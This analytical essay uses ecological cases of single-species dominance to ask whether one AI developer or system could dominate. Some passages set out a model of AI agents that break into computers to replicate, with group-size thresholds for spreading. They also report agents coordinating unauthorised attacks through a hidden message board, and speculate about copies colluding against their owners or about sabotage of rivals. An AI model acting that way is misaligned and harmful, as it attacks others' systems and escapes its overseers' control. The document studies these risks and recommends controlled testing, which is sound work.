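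## The conditions behind dominance, tested against AI competition

Six cases from nature differ widely in how one type became dominant, how far it spread and how long it lasted.

| Case | Route to dominance | Limiting resource | Change made to the environment | Extent | Duration | What survived | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gilbertiodendron* forest | Heavy seeds, shade-tolerant saplings, probably self-reinforcement | Light, available nitrogen | Deeper shade, thicker litter, less available nitrogen | 63–90% of canopy trees in blocks of thousands of hectares | At least 2,700 years at one site | Dozens of other tree species, at low numbers | Seeds that fall close to the parent |
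| Argentine ants | Huge colonies without internal fighting | Food, moist nest sites | Fewer native ants, so more sugar for the invaders | 6,000 km of European coast | About a century in Europe, 14 years on average in New Zealand | Few native ants above ground, most other small ground animals | Dry ground, rival supercolonies, perhaps disease |
| Nile perch | Predation, after overfishing of native fish | Prey | Fewer native fish to eat its young | Most of Lake Victoria | Peak in the 1980s and 1990s | One small native fish, some cichlids | Heavy fishing |
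| Cheatgrass | Fire, after overgrazing | Water in early spring | More frequent fires | Almost a third of the Great Basin, at 15% cover or more | About a century | Sagebrush across much of the region | Healthy perennial grasses |
| *Microcystis* blooms | Floating above rivals in calm water | Light | Darker water below | 411 square miles of Lake Erie in 2025 | Weeks to months | Diatoms and green algae | Cold, wind and mixing |
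| Oxygenic photosynthesis | Electrons from water, oxygen as waste | Phosphorus, light | Oxygen in air and water, less dissolved iron | The whole atmosphere and most sunlit water | More than two billion years | Anaerobes wherever oxygen is absent | Places without light or oxygen |

In all six cases, the dominant type made its surroundings worse for its rivals, but some rivals survived. Dominance lasted longest where nothing regularly reset the environment. For example, no season removes oxygen from the air the way winter ends a bloom every year.

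People helped start four of the six cases. They carried the ants and the grass to new continents, put the perch in the lake and fertilised the water where *Microcystis* blooms. Only *Gilbertiodendron* and oxygenic photosynthesis became dominant without such help. AI is closer to the first four, because people build it, pay for it and decide where it runs.

The extent of a takeover is harder to state than the table suggests. Glick and colleagues give the largest *Gilbertiodendron* blocks as several thousand hectares (tens of square kilometres), while Torti and colleagues mention stands of hundreds of square kilometres in which the species makes up over 90% of the canopy. The difference in tree diversity also depends on the area sampled. Peh and colleagues note that in plots 25 metres square, mixed forest has clearly more tree species than the stands, but that at Ituri the two have similar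 numbers over tens of hectares.

A dominant type doesn't necessarily use a place better than the mixture it replaced. *Gilbertiodendron* stands and neighbouring mixed forests hold about the same mass of wood above ground and produce new wood at about the same rate, according to studies that Peh and colleagues cite. Similarly, a developer's large market share would not prove that its users were better off.

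Torti and colleagues concluded that no single trait explains single-species dominance, and ter Steege and colleagues describe a framework in which different species reach it through different combinations of traits. A takeover therefore depends on whether the seven conditions below together stop a displaced competitor from recovering, not on how many of them are met.

### One shared limiting resource

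The leading AI developers all need electricity and advanced chips, most of which are made by one company, and they sell to many of the same customers. If nothing else mattered, they would be like Gause's two *Paramecium* species, which lived on the same food until one disappeared.

Companies can build more chip factories and power stations, whereas nobody can increase the sunlight that falls on a forest. But a larger supply of resources does not by itself save the weaker competitor. When researchers grew two species of lake algae together at phosphorus levels from very low to very high, one species excluded the other every time.

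Differences in use give better protection. In one large sample of American businesses, at least half of those that pay for AI pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two companies' models are probably not perfect substitutes. Some of those businesses may only be trying both before they choose.

Chip makers can also choose their buyers. A chip maker with only one buyer would have little power over prices, so it has a reason to keep several AI developers in business. A rich leading developer could still outbid the others in a shortage. The condition therefore holds fairly well for hardware, at least while chips are scarce, and less well for customers.

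### Success that feeds further success

A developer that sells more can buy more computing power, train better models and then sell more again. If its models also speed up its research, each improvement helps to produce the next.

So far this feedback has not been strong enough to keep a leader in front. OpenAI had half of business spending on models in 2023 and lost first place within two years. Outside investment let trailing companies buy computing power before they had the sales to pay for it, which weakened the link between current and future market share. This history is weaker evidence about feedback from AI that speeds up research, because that effect is new and may grow.

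Self-reinforcement could also arise among AI agents that spread without permission. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. When each agent works alone, the population N changes according to:

τ·dN/dt = N·(κ·q − μ)

Here τ is the length of one round of attempts, q is the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in each round. The population grows if q is above μ/κ. This is the invasion criterion again, since the threshold is the same for a small group as for a large one.

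If the agents instead work together on one attempt, the chance of success, p(N), can rise with their number. A success adds κ agents for every existing one, and the population grows only if p(N) is above μ/κ. A small group can therefore shrink while a larger group of identical agents spreads. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

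Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through branching possibilities, in which each further step multiplies the work. With invented numbers, their equation could be p(N) = 1 − 0.95 × N^(−0.05), which gives a single agent a 5% chance of success. If κ is 1 and defenders remove 20% of the agents in each round, ten agents have a 15% chance and shrink in number, while 100 have a 25% chance and grow. The threshold between shrinking and growing is about 31 agents, and it rises to about 9,800 if defenders remove 40%.

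A safety test on a few agents could miss this danger, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing progressively larger groups in controlled conditions and repeating the tests for each new generation of models. They present their model as a framework for discussion, not a forecast. It assumes that agents never run out of computers to break into and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, and both assumptions favour growth. It also covers conflict between agents and defenders, not between AIs.

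### Power to worsen rivals' conditions

Argentine ants can reduce the number of native ants by more than 90%, according to research cited in *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems*. A leading AI developer could harm its competitors by reserving scarce chips years ahead, selling below cost, hiring away their researchers or lobbying for rules that smaller companies cannot afford to follow.

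It might also be able to attack rivals directly. Crawley and Tanaka describe an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems, shared the security flaws they had found and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations. The agents were pursuing rewards for their tasks, not trying to put a rival out of business, but a developer or an AI that wanted to cripple a competitor could use the same skills.

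Much of what AI developers do also helps their rivals. A *Gilbertiodendron* tree only takes light from the seedlings below it, whereas AI developers can train on the answers of a rival's released model and use its published methods without having to discover them. In the Lotka–Volterra model, such help lowers a21, the harm the leader does to its competitor. A developer can stop helping by keeping its best model private, but it then loses the sales from that model.

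The ants' effect was also narrower than the 90% figure implies. *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, a study of seven New Zealand cities, found fewer native ants above ground where the invaders were common, but no detectable effect on ants that forage underground. Most other groups of small animals were also unaffected, and the group that includes aphids and other sap-sucking bugs did better. A dominant competitor can harm its close rivals while having little effect on others, so developers of specialised AI might survive a price war that ruined the makers of general chatbots.

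### Few enemies or disturbances

A long period without disturbance seems to help *Gilbertiodendron* stay dominant. Tovar, Harris and colleagues report in *Tropical monodominant forest resilience to climate change in Central Africa* that the stand which has lasted at least 2,700 years shows no sign of fire for 2,400 of them. But the regional climate varied over the same period, and nearby mixed and swamp forests changed while the stand did not. The species tolerates between 1,300 and 2,460 millimetres of rain a year, so a change in climate that altered nearby forests may not have disturbed it.

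AI has not been that stable. New training methods have changed the order of the leading companies more than once in three years, and SpaceXAI, a newcomer, has gained paying customers. But disturbance does not always help the weaker side. Fire helps cheatgrass against sagebrush, and a collapse in AI investment could put the smaller developers out of business while the richest survived.

Enemies protect diversity only if they do most harm to whichever type is common. Insects and diseases that build up around a common tree species do this. Competition law could have a similar effect, because it restricts dominant companies more than small ones. In the invented pair of species with a12 = 0.5 and a21 = 1.2, species 1 excludes species 2. Raising a11, the limit that species 1 puts on itself, from 1 to 1.3 lets species 2 return and settle at about 17% of the individuals. A safety rule that costs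 every developer the same amount would not protect diversity in this way, and might hurt small developers most.

Like courts, coalitions of weaker rivals would act mainly against the leader. Both checks could fail if the leader acted before courts and rivals could respond, or if it gained control of the government meant to restrain it.

Evidence that enemies can end an established takeover is mixed. LeBrun and colleagues wiped out two large populations of tawny crazy ants by deliberately infecting them with a pathogen. The disappearance of Argentine ants from 40% of the surveyed New Zealand sites is less certain. Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* quotes the scientist Ward, who put the chance of finding the ants with current methods at only 50–60%. At 55%, a single search would miss 45% of populations even if every one had survived. Householders and pest controllers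 had also removed some. Failed searches cannot easily explain why many of the populations surveyors found had shrunk to one or two nests, so some decline probably happened.

### A small or uniform environment

In the Amazon, single species dominate most often on the rarest soil types, perhaps because few species specialise in each.

Computing looks much more uniform than natural habitats. The same model can run in any data centre with suitable chips, and it can write both contracts and software. Having many niches protects diversity only when being well suited to one makes a competitor less suited to another. If the best model at one task is usually the best at the rest, having many different tasks will not preserve a large number of developers.

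Such trade-offs exist, but it isn't clear how large they are. A cheap, fast model suits some work better than an expensive one that reasons for an hour, and different companies lead in chatbots, business spending and platforms for agents. However, a single developer can offer both kinds of model.

National borders may matter more than tasks. The American and Chinese governments have strong reasons not to depend on each other's AI for defence, so each can keep a domestic developer in business even if foreign models are better. A few developers would probably survive as a result, perhaps one in each bloc. But borders would not stop one developer from dominating its bloc, or stop an AI from spreading abroad if it could take control of foreign computers.

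### Little conflict among copies

Copies of an AI model could cooperate even more closely than the ants of one supercolony. The copies have the same abilities, can exchange text quickly and might pursue the same goal without bargaining. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post, argues that coordination, more than intelligence, is already AI systems' main advantage over people.

That argument is about people, however. If every leading developer's agents coordinate well, coordination gives none of them a lead over the others.

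Copies of one model also work for different owners. Two law firms on opposite sides of a case can both use Claude, and each expects its copy to try to win. An ant worker, by contrast, brings food back to the colony whichever nest it lives in. The condition would be met if copies favoured one another over the people they worked for, or if one owner ran most of the copies. Models used as judges have been found to prefer models similar to themselves, which hints at such favouritism, though a preference for similar answers falls well short of an alliance.

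The largest ant supercolony has not absorbed the rest of its species. Moffett counts three other Argentine ant colonies that compete with it. Copies of one AI model could likewise cooperate without displacing rival models.

### Traits that rivals cannot acquire

Trees and ants cannot copy whatever made their competitor successful, whereas some bacteria acquired the genes for using oxygen.

AI developers are more like the bacteria. As long as they keep learning from one another, a better method gives its inventor a temporary lead and then improves the whole field.

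Some advantages are much harder to copy than a training method. A rival that learns exactly how a model was made still needs the chips to make it. A lasting monopoly would therefore more likely rest on hardware, or on developing new methods faster than old ones leak, than on any one discovery.

### How much a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how much AI improves before the follower catches up to where the leader is now. If both developers' AIs double in ability every T weeks and one is L weeks ahead, the leader's advantage is always:

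ratio = 2^(L/T)

With a 12-week lead, the ratio is 2^0.5, or 1.41, if the doubling time is 24 weeks, and 2^6, or 64, if the doubling time is two weeks.

If ability translated directly into competitive strength, Chesson's condition would let both developers survive the slow race if their niche overlap was below 1/1.41, or 0.71. In the fast race, they would need almost no overlap, less than 1/64, or about 0.016.

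An AI's competitive advantage may be smaller than its lead in ability. If a weaker AI can already do a customer's accounts correctly, the customer has little reason to pay for one that is 64 times as able. If competitive strength rose only with the square root of ability, a 64-fold lead in ability would give an 8-fold advantage. In a cyberattack or a race to invent weapons, the same lead might give a larger advantage.

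The ratio stays constant only under exponential growth. Write S for an AI's ability, and suppose that the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.9:

| Growth law | Time t | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dS/dt = √S | 10 | 36 | 35.4 | 1.02 |
| dS/dt = S | Any | – | – | 1.11 |
| dS/dt = S² | 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

Under the last law, S = 1/(1/S₀ − t), where S₀ is the starting value. The leader's ability would become infinite at t = 1, when the follower had reached only 9. The follower is never more than about 0.11 units of time behind, but the leader does most of its growing in the last 0.11 units before t = 1. Physical limits would stop this growth, and the follower would reach the same limits soon after the leader unless the leader had prevented it.

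The case for a singleton therefore requires accelerating growth, or exponential growth with a doubling time much shorter than the lead. The case for several lasting powers requires slowing growth, a lead that is short compared with the doubling time, or niches different enough to offset the gap. The speed of copying matters as much as the growth law. If followers always needed 12 weeks to copy an advance while the doubling time fell from 24 weeks to 12, the leader's advantage would rise from a factor of 1.41 to a factor of 2.

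A large but temporary lead is useful only if the leader can act on it in time. Suppose growth stops at a ceiling, and the follower reaches it 12 weeks after the leader. To cut the follower's business to 1% of its former size in that time, the leader would have to halve it about every 13 days. Customers with contracts and working software seldom switch that fast. An attack that disabled the follower's data centres could work within hours, so the singleton argument is more plausible if it relies on force or sabotage than on ordinary sales.

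Natural cases provide almost no evidence about accelerating growth. A tree or an ant queen can leave only so many offspring a year, so a population can't sustain growth faster than exponential. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the growth rate per agent rises as agents become more numerous, but it levels off at (κ − μ)/τ once nearly every attempt succeeds, and growth becomes exponential. Natural cases can't show whether AI research can accelerate for long, because that depends on how research works.

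### Selected cases and deliberate action

All six natural cases ended in dominance, so they cannot show how often the same conditions fail to produce it. *Prioria copaifera* forms single-species stands around Panama's swamps partly because it tolerates flooding, but Torti and colleagues point out that other flood-tolerant trees are rare there. Someone who studied only *Prioria* would therefore overestimate how much flood tolerance contributes to dominance.

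The Amazon survey gives a rough idea of the size of this error. One species made up at least half the trees in 2.6% of the plots. Suppose that some condition that favours dominance, such as a tree that makes the soil worse for others, was present in 90% of those plots and 30% of the rest. The condition would look almost essential to someone who visited only the dominated plots. But only about 7% of the plots with the condition would be dominated, because dominated plots with the condition would make up about 2.3% of all plots (0.9 × 0.026), while other plots with it would make up about 29% (0.3 × 0.974).

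That 7% is not a sound estimate for AI, because the percentages for the condition are invented and a hectare of forest is a poor stand-in for a world market. Other industries might provide a better starting rate. Economists have long-established theories of market dominance and how new competitors enter, but researchers have hardly begun to apply them to markets for AI agents, according to *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026).

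Trees also do not plan. *Gilbertiodendron* does not set out to shade its competitors, and a mixed forest cannot anticipate its spread and organise against it. AI developers and governments can read forecasts, pass laws, form alliances and redesign their products before a takeover is complete. A leader has the same foresight, and could buy a small rival while it was still cheap or vary its models so that one flaw could not disable them all. Foresight therefore makes every natural rate a less reliable guide to AI, but does not clearly favour either outcome.

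People have domesticated, to some degree, 85 of the tree and palm species in the Amazon's forests. Ter Steege and colleagues found that a domesticated species was the most abundant in 201 of 1,946 survey plots, or about 10%, although the 85 would make up under 2% of the species in the survey. People may have planted these species where they lived, or they may have domesticated plants that were already common. The most abundant species was a palm in almost nine out of ten of those 201 plots, so the traits of palms could explain part of the pattern.

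*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses ecology more quantitatively. It derives three indicators of risk from population and ecosystem models to illustrate how such models could inform AI policy, and it discusses the limitations of this analysis. Any such indicator depends on its model's assumptions. In the invented example of spreading agents, doubling the rate at which defenders remove them raised the threshold from about 31 agents to about 9,800, so a warning level set for one state of computer security could be badly wrong for another.

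Researchers could test the invasion criterion directly in simulated markets. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* describes a setting in which AI agents compete for users who change their behaviour with experience, while researchers track market share, customer retention and market concentration. In such a setting, researchers could cut an established agent to 1% of the users and see whether it recovered, then repeat the test with higher switching costs or a leader that learned from its extra users. The result would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones, and researchers could check the resemblance against records of companies that have lost and regained customers.
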